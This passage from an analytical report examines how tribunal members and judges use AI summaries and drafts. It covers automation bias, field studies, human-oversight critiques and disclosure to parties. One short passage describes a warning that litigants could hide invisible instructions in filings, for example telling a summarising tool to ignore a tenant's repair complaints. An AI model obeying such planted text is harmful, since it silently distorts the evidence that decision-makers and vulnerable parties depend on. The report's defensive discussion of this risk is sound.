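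Worledge and colleagues suggest that a similar tool could help staff review evictions where the tenant has not responded, since these also involve comparing leases with rent ledgers. Nobody has tested this. In the invented eviction case, such a tool would have a good chance of catching the inflated arrears figure, but it would check for the broken furnace only if someone had listed disrepair as a requirement. The researchers plan a year-long study with the Los Angeles court, which should show whether staff check the recommendations less carefully as they get used to them.

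### Summaries and answers for officials

The Los Angeles tool directs users back to the file, whereas a summary gives them something to read instead. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that compared the two approaches with 206 law students working on legal complaints. When AI highlighted the important passages, the students worked 30% faster with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone did not improve their speed or the quality of their work. The experiment dates from 2024, so summaries by newer models might help more.

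In the United Kingdom, Home Office caseworkers, who make the first decision on asylum claims before any appeal to a tribunal, can use GPT-4o to summarise the transcript of an applicant's interview. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots of this tool and another that searches policy documents. Johari (2026) reports that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or had information missing, and that 23% of users reported less than full confidence. The Home Office completed the rollout in April 2026, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a critical briefing by a digital rights campaigner and a university researcher. The 9% figure doesn't show how many decisions were affected. A caseworker may correct a bad summary by returning to the transcript, but may otherwise refuse a claim because of a missing sentence.

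An AI chatbot helped caseworkers in the United States who guide people through benefit programs such as Medicaid. Its developer, Nava, describes a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers saw AI answers to hypothetical client questions. The Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that their accuracy improved by an average of 40%, with the largest gains on the hardest questions. In a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, however, caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time. Their task was also easier to support than a tribunal member's, because a question about program rules usually has an answer in a manual.

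### Judges in working courts

The largest experiment took place in Pakistan's trial courts, where judges used AI on their own cases. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly divided 1,559 judges into three groups. One group of 1,197 received a chatbot called JudgeGPT and training in using it for judicial work. Another 180 received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 took only the general course. JudgeGPT uses OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes. Its answers cite passages that the judge can open and check.

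Training strongly affected how much the judges used the chatbot. Those with specific training sent it an average of about 212 prompts, compared with about 25 for those who took the general course. Districts where more judges had both the chatbot and the training resolved more cases. In a district with the median level of exposure, where about a fifth of judges had both, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell very slightly.

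The gain in resolved cases is less certain than might be expected from such a large experiment. Mehmood and colleagues assigned the chatbot to individual judges, but Pakistan's court records count cases only by district, and just one year of records was available after the rollout. The estimated gain of 6.3% also seems large. If it came entirely from the fifth of judges who had both the chatbot and the training, each would have had to resolve about 30% more cases. Yet judges with the training logged in only 56 times on average, roughly once or twice a week.

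It is harder still to tell whether the rulings improved. The researchers had a GPT model compare rulings that the same judge had written before and after the experiment, and the comparisons showed a slight improvement among judges who had the chatbot and specific training. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample of these comparisons. Their combined judgment matched the model's results about 71% of the time, close to the 73% rate at which they agreed with each other. But the model and the lawyers assessed the written rulings, and a clear, well-argued ruling can still get the facts wrong. The steady appeal rate is only modest reassurance, because many people with good grounds for appeal cannot afford one. Reversals by higher courts will take years to show up in the data.

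Judges' chat records show that they used JudgeGPT most often for legal research, but about a fifth of requests asked it to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning on its own, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. Training moved judges towards editing and summarising, and made them more likely to reach a decision first and use AI only to write it up. How a tribunal trains its members may therefore matter as much as which tool it buys.

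An older kind of AI tool gives judges a score for the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another crime if released before trial. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, identifies the first randomised field experiment on how these scores affect judges' decisions. Magesh and colleagues note that the experiment involved only one judge, so its results may not hold for others.

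### Language models deciding cases alone

If a model could decide cases more reliably than people, human review might make the results worse. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, tested whether language models are more reliable by giving them cases that other researchers had already given to judges.

The first test in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The judges had to decide whether to uphold the conviction of a general who had supported an army that committed atrocities. The researchers varied whether precedent favored the conviction and whether the general seemed sympathetic. The judges tended to favor the sympathetic general and gave precedent little weight. GPT-4o followed precedent and gave little weight to sympathy,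 as law students had in an earlier version of the experiment.

The second test used a more ordinary dispute. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran had OpenAI's GPT-5 decide which state's law applied to a car accident. A passenger had suffered pain, disfigurement and similar harm valued at $750,000. Kansas law capped damages for such harm at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. A fixed rule required a Wyoming court to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court had to choose the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to be the state where both parties lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party seemed more sympathetic, which gave eight versions of the case.

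GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and gave the expected answer in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment had done so only 52% of the time. Posner and Saran also tried other models:

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
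| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The strongest models do far better than the judges on this measure, and they also do better than the GPT-4o used in the first test. Findings about weaker models can therefore go out of date quickly. One study that Posner and Saran cite found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 often gave different answers to exactly the same legal question, in up to half of cases for some models. GPT-5 never did so on the accident case, even when the researchers changed the instructions.

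The judges' departures from the expected answer may not have been mistakes. South Dakota's test leaves room for judgment, and Posner and Saran doubt that it permits only one result. The judges also seem to have disliked the cap, since they applied Kansas law in 31% of cases when the expected answers called for 46%. Some may have misread the file, while others may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation. This matters for evictions because Ontario's members have to weigh the circumstances as well as the debt, and a decision-maker that always applies the strictest reading of the law could weigh those circumstances badly.

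The model also had an easier task than most tribunal members. An earlier judge had already found the facts, lawyers for both sides had written arguments, and the file included the full text of every legal source they cited. A tenant without a lawyer would not provide a file like this. GPT-5 decided the case 200 times, but Posner and Saran accept that this is closer to asking one judge 200 times than asking 200 judges. The result shows that the model is reliable on one legal problem, not how it would do on others.

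### What agreement between adjudicators shows

Two tenants with the same arrears and the same broken furnace should get the same result, whichever member hears their cases. If AI help makes members more alike, that could be one of its main benefits, and the Colorado trial offers some evidence that it does. Two adjudicators reported that the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed, and they asked 1.1 more questions on average when they used it. Reviewers strongly preferred their colleagues' drafts to these two adjudicators' drafts when the drafts were written without AI, but that gap disappeared when they were written with it.

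In this case the weaker adjudicators seem to have improved, rather than the stronger ones getting worse. But the finding is based on only two people, whom the researchers chose based on their answers to a survey about the tool. The model had also learned from the department's most experienced adjudicators, and members of the same department judged the results. If those experienced adjudicators habitually overlook some kind of question, the tool could spread the habit without any reviewer noticing.

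Agreement can also rise when accuracy does not. Suppose that two members each decide 10% of cases wrongly and that their mistakes are unrelated. If every case has two possible outcomes, the members agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Suppose two members decide the same cases, each with two possible outcomes, and each member is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. They agree in 82% of cases and are both wrong in 1%. If both instead always follow an AI tool that is also wrong 10% of the time, they agree in every case but are both wrong in 10%.

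GPT-4.1 made this kind of consistent error in the accident case. It always applied the law of the state where both people lived, which was the expected answer under South Dakota's test but the wrong one under Wyoming's. If a group of judges had relied on it, they would have all agreed with each other and misapplied the Wyoming rule in every case.

Shared errors also disadvantage particular groups. An overworked member may overlook a photograph in any file, but a tool that cannot interpret photographs would disadvantage every tenant who relies on them. Asking the tribunal to review its order may not help if the reviewing member uses the same tool. On the other hand, once someone finds a shared error, it is easier to correct than hundreds of unrelated lapses by individual members, because the tribunal can fix the tool and reopen the affected cases.

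To tell whether adjudicators are becoming more consistent or just making the same errors, researchers need a right answer that does not come from the tool or its users. Worledge and colleagues had one because their assistants had reviewed every file in advance. The Colorado researchers had only the reviewers' preferences. Many tribunal questions have no agreed answer. For example, two careful members could reasonably disagree about whether a family should have another two months to move.

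### Contested hearings

No experiment has measured how AI help affects rulings in contested evictions with oral evidence. Judges in Pakistan hear witnesses, but the study there counted resolved cases and appeals and did not examine whether judges believed the right witnesses.

Researchers have not measured whether AI help changes what evidence members ask for, how they remember testimony, or how many tenants lose their homes. Suppose the landlord testifies that a contractor repaired the furnace in February, and the tenant testifies that nobody came. A member who has read an AI summary that barely mentions the furnace may not think to ask for the contractor's invoice. If the member instead sees an AI draft after the hearing, its confident account of the arrears could affect how the member remembers the tenant's testimony. AI could also help, for instance by pointing out before the hearing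 that the landlord's file contains no invoice.

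## Why a member may miss errors in an AI draft

In the invented eviction case, the AI's draft order cites a ruling that does not exist, overstates the arrears by $1,800 and leaves out the broken furnace. The member could find all three errors using a legal database and the 90-page file, but may still sign the order. Working conditions at a busy tribunal make careful checking difficult, and people tend to trust an answer that looks finished even when they have time to check it.

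### What a reviewer needs

Members need to be able to trace a statement in the draft to the evidence behind it. When the UK Home Office piloted its tool for summarising asylum interviews, the designers left out references to the transcript to keep the software simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search a transcript that could exceed 50 pages. EIN, which reports on immigration law, describes a legal opinion arguing more broadly that the Home Office's tools filter what the decision-maker sees, because they write new text instead of indexing the original material. In the eviction case, the member has the whole file, but some of the tenant's messages are in Portuguese.

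Members usually have little time to check drafts. Suppose a member hears twelve cases in a day and receives a draft order for each. If reading a file properly takes half an hour, checking the drafts takes six hours, and the member may have another twelve hearings the next day.

A member also has to know the law well enough to notice when a draft has skipped a required question, but some of Ontario's members join without legal training. Many learn from colleagues. Mackenzie (2025), a former adjudicator, recalls in *AI and the further erosion of collegiality* how members of a Canadian labour tribunal talked through their work over morning coffee, and worries that new members will take their "dumb question" to a chatbot instead. Nobody has measured this effect, but if it is real, members who rely on AI could gradually become worse at checking it.

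Members have the legal authority to reject any draft, but procedures and career concerns can discourage them from doing so. Some agencies outside tribunals require staff to justify in writing any departure from an algorithm's advice and to get a supervisor's approval. At a tribunal, a supervisor's veto would breach the member's independence, but even having to fill in a simple form would make signing the draft easier than rejecting it. Members who depend on reappointment may also not want a reputation as the tribunal's slowest member.

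Finally, a member who has signed fifty sound drafts has little reason to suspect the next one, and because few tenants appeal, the member may never hear about the mistakes. The parties have more reason to read closely. According to the R Street Institute, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out made-up quotes and misstated cases in them.

### Automation bias and anchoring

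Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it leaves out. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) explains that researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, accepting false information, and errors of omission, failing to notice a problem that the machine also missed. In the eviction case, signing an order for $10,800 would be an error of commission, and overlooking the furnace would be an error of omission. Omissions may be especially hard to catch in AI-drafted medical notes too, according to the research review *For the record*.

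Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or suggestion one sees. A member who would have given the tenant until the end of August to leave might settle on mid-July after reading a draft that says 30 June. Studies collected in *Man and machine* show that judges do this without AI too. A landlord's written argument can have the same effect. But a tribunal that drafts every order with AI would give the member an anchor in every case.

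A machine's output can also change what people pay attention to. In experiments, judges, law students and members of the public who saw a defendant's risk score gave more weight to risk than to other considerations. People generally did not realise that the algorithm was influencing them. A draft order that devotes four paragraphs to missed rent could similarly make the debt seem more important than the tenant's circumstances.

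The strength of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the design of the software and whether people expect to answer for their mistakes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes in its review of medical studies that people also defer more to outputs that are hard to verify independently. This is a problem for a tribunal because the omissions that matter most to tenants are the hardest to verify.

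An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which did not involve a language model, shows how strong the effect can be. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product might be wrong less often, but the experiment suggests that experience alone does not protect a reviewer.

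### Experiments on checking AI's work

The best evidence on how people check text written by language models comes from medicine. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors a task much like a tribunal member's. The doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors, and could edit each reply before sending it. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the design.

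According to epocrates, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies that a doctor caught an error only 25% to 35% of the time. All but one of the doctors sent at least one faulty reply, according to Medical Economics. Yet 75% considered the drafts safe. This was a small simulation with fictional patients, so the doctors may have taken less care than usual.

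Training in how to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average and the others 84.9%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

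How often people catch an AI's errors depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. The participants corrected 82% of mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% when they had to apply the rules for what counted as an emission, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. In an eviction order, a wrong total resembles the swapped digits, while misjudging whether a broken furnace is a serious breach resembles the misapplied rule.

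Beck and colleagues also offered half the participants a chance at a bonus for accuracy, but this made no meaningful difference. Participants who had to enter the correct figure themselves rejected fewer suggestions, apparently because rejecting one meant more work. They were no less accurate, because they also changed fewer correct figures. Tribunal members have more training than these participants and more at stake, but rewriting a paragraph of an order takes much more effort than typing a number.

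Citations can help reviewers or mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors questions about skin disease. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw a language model's answer with links to its medical sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

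Doctors who had the right answer were more likely to abandon it when the AI's wrong answer seemed to have good sources. When none of the AI's citations seemed to support its wrong answer, doctors kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the questions with convincing citations may have been harder. Still, a tribunal should not assume that a draft is safe just because every paragraph has a link.

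Other experiments found fewer mistakes of this kind. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether a sample was above a threshold. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

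*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which AI help made pathologists' diagnoses of lung tissue less accurate in 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%. In 12 of these, the harm was attributed to a pathologist adopting the AI's mistake. The rate was low partly because the AI was wrong only 120 times, so pathologists were misled in about one in ten of the cases where they could have been.

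### Rejecting good advice

People also reject correct advice from machines. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. GPT-4 is an old model, but a later trial reviewed in *AI Consilium* (2026) found a similar pattern. AI help improved doctors' diagnoses, but they did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

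Distrust of AI can also lead people to reject correct suggestions. In the emissions experiment, people with negative attitudes to AI did this more often, although they also caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall. In the skin disease study, doctors who had started with a wrong answer ignored the AI's correct one about 36% of the time.

A member who rejects only certain kinds of drafts is more worrying than one who distrusts them all. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and so detained more people. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. At a landlord-tenant tribunal, a member might routinely accept drafts that order eviction and rewrite only those that favor the tenant, or do the reverse. In either case, the member could point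 to many edits as proof of independent review.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

The findings about judges come from the survey of evidence in Green (2021), *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green also examined 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed that people must keep their discretion, and seven called for human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which most of the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably.

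This objection also applies to the "meaningful" standard. The policies that used it expected reviewers to have the power to disagree with the algorithm, to understand how it works and to weigh all the relevant information. But Green found that people with the power to disagree often use it badly. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Automation bias also persists after training and explicit instructions to verify.

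If human oversight does not work, requiring it can do harm. An agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to fix or abandon, on the assumption that a person will catch the errors. The requirement also shifts blame from the leaders who chose the tool to the staff who operate it. Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work and the companies behind the system blamed its users, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

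Officials still offer this kind of reassurance. In April 2026 a member of the UK Parliament asked how the Home Office was monitoring its asylum tools. The minister began by explaining that the summarising tool had a "human in the loop" design and that caseworkers could not use it to decide a claim (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). That describes who decides the claim, but not whether caseworkers notice errors in a summary.

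Human review sometimes works well, and this is the strongest reply to Green. The doctors in the skin disease study corrected almost five errors for every right answer they abandoned, and Chanda and colleagues describe the doctors' reliance on the AI as "discriminating". *For the record* cites research in which human review cut the share of computer-transcribed medical notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

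Better design can also help, as Green accepts. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgments of three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Prompting people to decide before they see the AI's suggestion is also promising.

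Much of Green's evidence concerns algorithms that predict things such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A judge cannot look up whether such a prediction is right, but a tribunal member can check a draft against a rent ledger. Green also points out that it is contradictory to let judges use risk scores only if the scores don't change the result, since such scores would be pointless. A drafting tool, however, can save writing time without changing any outcome.

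The argument about blame is harder to answer. The law makes a tribunal member responsible for the ruling, and parties benefit from having someone accountable. But the tribunal's leaders choose the software and set the caseload. If they give members forty drafts a day and then discipline one for missing an error, they are blaming the member for a problem they helped create, as Green describes.

Green would require agencies to present evidence that both the tool and the planned human review work, and to get public approval, before using them. The proposal would not ban algorithms or abandon human oversight. The newer experiments fit this proposal well, since they suggest that the quality of review varies widely with the task and the software.

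### When AI drafts reduce errors

Imperfect review may still be acceptable, because members who work alone also make mistakes. Suppose that a share *e* of AI drafts contain a serious error, and that members catch and fix a share *d* of those errors. Out of 1,000 drafts, the tribunal issues this many wrong orders:

1,000 × e × (1 − d)

If unaided members get a share *h* of their orders wrong, AI drafting breaks even when e × (1 − d) = h. Members therefore need to catch at least this share of the errors:

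d = 1 − h/e

The numbers in the following table are invented. They assume that unaided members get 5% of orders wrong, or 50 in every 1,000.

| Drafts with a serious error | Errors that members catch | Wrong orders per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 40 |
| 10% | 50% | 50 |
| 10% | 30% | 70 |
| 6% | 20% | 48 |
| 2% | 0% | 20 |

If 10% of drafts are faulty, members have to catch half of the errors just to be as accurate as they are without AI. The doctors who checked replies to patients caught fewer than half.

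The formula leaves out errors that members introduce into sound drafts. If members wrongly change the result in 1% of the 900 sound drafts, they add nine wrong orders, which raises the total in the first row from 40 to 49 and removes nearly all of the benefit.

The total also doesn't show which errors remain. Suppose 60 of the 100 faulty drafts contain visible mistakes, such as wrong sums, and the other 40 omit important evidence. If members catch 90% of the visible mistakes and 20% of the omissions, they issue 38 wrong orders, which is better than 50. But 32 of those 38 omit important evidence. The tribunal could report fewer errors overall while tenants with a good defence did worse than before.

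Nobody knows the value of *h* for evictions. The Los Angeles court that took part in the default judgment research had wrongly granted six of 92 sampled requests, or 6.5%. Studies of asylum and immigration cases in *Man and machine* found extreme differences between judges even when courts assigned the cases at random, which suggests that some unaided judges are often wrong. The higher *h* is, the easier it is for AI to help. In the skin disease study, doctors got 29% of the questions wrong on their own and 17% with AI. A tribunal whose members rarely make mistakes in routine cases has less to gain from AI.

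### Whether checking costs more than drafting saves

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided against generative AI because it expected double-checking the output to cost more than the tools would save. The Action Committee survey also gives the risk to the tribunal's reputation as a reason, since the tribunal has criticised and penalised parties for using AI carelessly.

Checking an AI draft against its sources can take up most of the time the tool saves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a member without a drafting tool spends 30 minutes reading a file and 40 minutes writing the order, a total of 70 minutes. With the tool, the member still reads the file for 30 minutes, then spends 5 minutes instructing the tool and 10 minutes editing the draft. The total is 45 minutes, a saving of 25. If the member also spends 20 minutes comparing each statement in the draft with its source,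 the saving falls to 5 minutes, and an awkward case or a slow search would eliminate it.

How much time AI drafting saves depends heavily on the type of order. It saves little if a template already lets the member complete a simple arrears order in ten minutes, but it can save more in a case that needs eight pages of reasons. Slaw's *Could Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Writing Improve Access to Justice?* reports that Ontario's trial courts take over three months on average to release a judgment after a trial, and the Federal Court over five. If writing causes much of that delay, faster drafting would help people waiting for a decision.

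A member would save the most time by not reading the file, which would cut their work in the example from 70 minutes to 15. But they would then no longer be reviewing the case. A tribunal that reports large time savings from AI drafting should therefore be able to show that its members still read the evidence.

The Home Office pilot shows how a trial can leave out the time spent checking AI output. By their own records, caseworkers with AI summaries reviewed interview transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%. That figure does not count the time of the technical specialists who had already checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. A sample of decisions showed no change in quality, but the caseworkers in the sample had never received the summaries that the specialists removed.

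Research on doctors' messages partly supports the Civil Resolution Tribunal. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots edited nearly all the AI drafts they used. Many felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 patient conversations suggesting that editing an AI reply may take longer than writing one. The Colorado trial with unemployment adjudicators found almost no time savings.

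Other evidence suggests the opposite. Law students who checked default judgments with AI were faster and more accurate. Legal editors for Canada's federal tribunals became more comfortable using machine translation for first drafts as it improved. In both tasks, the reviewer can compare the output with a definite source, such as a payment record or the original sentence.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's conclusion is therefore reasonable for drafting orders, but too broad if applied to every use of generative AI. The tribunal also relied on demonstrations and has not published a timed comparison. Members may have to do some of the "double-checking" anyway, since they must consider the evidence whoever writes the first draft.

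### If the models make fewer mistakes

More accurate models strengthen the case for AI drafting. If only 2% of drafts contain a serious error, the tribunal in the table issues 20 wrong orders per 1,000 even if members catch none of the errors, compared with 50 without AI. But if better drafts make members less watchful, a modest improvement in the drafts can lead to more wrong orders. For example, if the share of faulty drafts falls from 10% to 6%, but the share of errors that members catch falls from 60% to 20%, wrong orders rise from 40 to 48 per 1,000.

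There is some evidence that people relax in this way. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants searched images for target letters while a mock AI drew boxes around the likely ones. As the AI became more accurate, participants did better overall but more often accepted a box around the wrong letter. When the AI performed badly, participants who noticed this searched more thoroughly and found more of the targets it had missed.

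Beck and colleagues found no such effect. They showed some participants three correct suggestions at the start and others three wrong ones, and both groups did about equally well on the next seven. Three examples may be too few to change anyone's habits. A tribunal member would see hundreds of drafts over many months, and none of these experiments lasted that long.

Better models do not make checking quicker, because the member has to read the same 90 pages whether omissions are rare or common. At 30 minutes per file, 1,000 files take 500 hours. If 10% of the drafts are faulty and members catch 60% of the errors, they fix 60 orders, or one for every 8 hours of reading. If only 1% are faulty, they fix six, or one for every 83 hours. Preventing a wrongful eviction may justify two weeks of a member's time, but a manager with a backlog would see members spend 500 hours to change six orders, and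 review time would be an obvious thing to cut.

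## What parties must be told, and what they can answer

If members have too little time to check AI output, the parties could do some of the checking. A tenant knows which photographs she uploaded, and a landlord knows which payments came in. But they can only correct a summary or draft they have seen, and members do not normally share their working papers.

Procedural fairness requires a member to tell the parties about material that could decide the case, including facts the member found independently, but not about the member's own thinking. A useful test for AI output is whether the member would have to disclose the same words if a colleague had written them. The member may have to disclose a colleague's new legal point, but not a colleague's grammar corrections.

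### Summaries of evidence on file

Some courts already use generative AI to summarise documents. CEPEJ, a Council of Europe body that works on court efficiency, includes a survey of member states in its guidelines, *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative pour les tribunaux* (2025). Of the 33 responses, 46% reported generative AI in their courts, most often for summarising documents and helping with editing.

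An accurate summary adds nothing to the case that the parties have not already seen and had a chance to answer. In a tenancy dispute, for example, the landlord has seen the tenant's photographs and the tenant has seen the landlord's ledger. A member who asks a clerk for a two-page summary does not have to send it to the parties, and the same should apply to an AI summary.

This holds only if the member also considers the evidence itself. Suppose the summary reduces the tenant's 40 pages about the furnace to "tenant reports heating fault", and the member reads nothing else. The tenant has answered the landlord's case, but not the summary's description of hers. Sending her the summary would help her correct it, but the member would still have to read the file.

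Sharing a summary can also expose tampering. The Council of Europe warns courts that parties may hide instructions in documents, for example as invisible text, to manipulate an AI tool. A landlord could hide an instruction in a filing telling the tool to ignore complaints about repairs. The member might never notice the omission, but a tenant who saw the summary would notice that her complaint about the furnace was missing.

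### VP Evans v HMRC

Judge Christopher McNall, a British tax judge, has explained how he used AI summaries in the First-tier Tribunal case *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). The case involved eleven appeals about capital gains tax and offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. At this stage he was deciding only whether HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, had to disclose more documents, as the taxpayers wanted. Both sides agreed that he could decide this without a hearing, and he worked from five written submissions and their enclosures.

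Near the end of the ruling he wrote: "I have used AI in the production of this decision." He had used it "principally" to summarise the documents, treated the summaries as a first draft, and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He had not used it for legal research. He did not name the tool, but cited judicial guidance that required a private version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat. He took responsibility for the decision and wrote that weighing the arguments and framing the order had been entirely his own work.

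McNall did not think the law required him to disclose any of this. He noted that judges do not generally have to describe their preparatory work, but he considered disclosure appropriate in this case, the first in which he had used AI for a decision. He also cited a 2024 direction from the Senior President of Tribunals, who leads the UK's tribunal judges, to make full use of tools that help produce decisions quickly.

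McNall said the case suited AI because it raised a self-contained procedural question, the parties had set out their positions entirely in writing, and he had heard no evidence and did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. These features also make a bad summary easier to catch. For example, the taxpayers had eight documents from 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list, which helped persuade McNall that HMRC's search had been inadequate. If he had relied on a summary that left them out, the taxpayers' barristers could have seen from the ruling that he had overlooked them. The Council of Europe similarly recommends piloting AI in cases where all the evidence is documentary, such as claims for small fixed sums.

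A contested eviction has few of these features. The member may have to decide whether the landlord's contractor came in February, and the tenant has no barrister to compare the ruling with her evidence.

Press reports differed on what the AI had done. Irish Legal News' headline, *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* (2025), is broader than Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*, which is closer to McNall's own words. He used "first-draft" to describe the summaries, not the ruling. Some of their text may have ended up in the ruling's descriptions of each side's position, and in that sense AI may have helped draft it. But nothing in his account suggests that AI wrote the analysis or the order.

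McNall did not publish the summaries or his instructions to the tool, and the parties seem to have learned about the AI only when they received the ruling. Disclosure at that stage was probably enough for parties who had experienced lawyers and 56 days to seek permission to appeal, but it would be much less useful to a tenant facing eviction.

### Legal research

Members may look up the law without telling the parties, even when they use AI to do it. If both sides have already argued about a ruling, it makes no difference to them whether the member found it with a chatbot or in a book.

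The parties need to know when research turns up a new point that could decide the case. In the hypothetical eviction case, the AI's draft relies on a supposed ruling that tenants must complain about disrepair by registered letter. The tenant never addressed this because nobody had told her that it mattered how she complained. The member should give both sides a copy of the ruling and time to respond, as if a clerk had found it. This also protects against hallucinated rulings, since the member would have no copy to give.

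### Facts that neither party supplied

Fairness most clearly requires disclosure when the AI adds a fact. *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter* (Van Duin and Rietveld, 2025) describes a June 2024 case in which a Dutch judge had to decide how much a homeowner had lost because a neighbour's roof extension shaded his solar panels. The judge estimated the damages partly by using ChatGPT for the panels' lifespan and the average price of electricity. He put the average life of a panel from 2009 at 25 to 30 years, according to IamExpat's *Dutch judge uses ChatGPT as information source for verdict*.

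Such an estimate affects the award. If the shading cost the owner, say, €200 a year, five more years of assumed life would add €1,000. Either neighbour might have had a warranty or an installer's report with a better estimate.

*Judge uses ChatGPT*, a commentary by the Dutch law firm FLIB, compares a judge's use of ChatGPT with searching the internet. Under Dutch law, the parties must have a chance to comment on information that a judge uses to estimate damages. According to FLIB, most legal experts seem to think that this also applies to ChatGPT.

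Van Duin and Rietveld reject the comparison because an internet search leads to a source that the parties can examine, whereas a chatbot's answer is not itself a source. They see little point in asking the parties to comment on the answer, especially without the model version and the prompt. Their objection is a good reason to disclose more, but it doesn't justify disclosing nothing. The judge could have asked the parties for evidence of the panels' lifespan, or used ChatGPT to find a technical report and then sent them the report. The model version and the prompt would matter only if the judge still wanted to rely on the chatbot's answer.

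The same problem can arise in an eviction case. An AI draft might include information that isn't in the file, such as that a replacement furnace usually takes six weeks to arrive, or that the landlord has filed 30 similar applications this year. Ontario's Statutory Powers Procedure Act lets members rely on generally recognised technical facts within their specialised knowledge, but a member who has just learned something from a chatbot can hardly claim that it falls within that knowledge.

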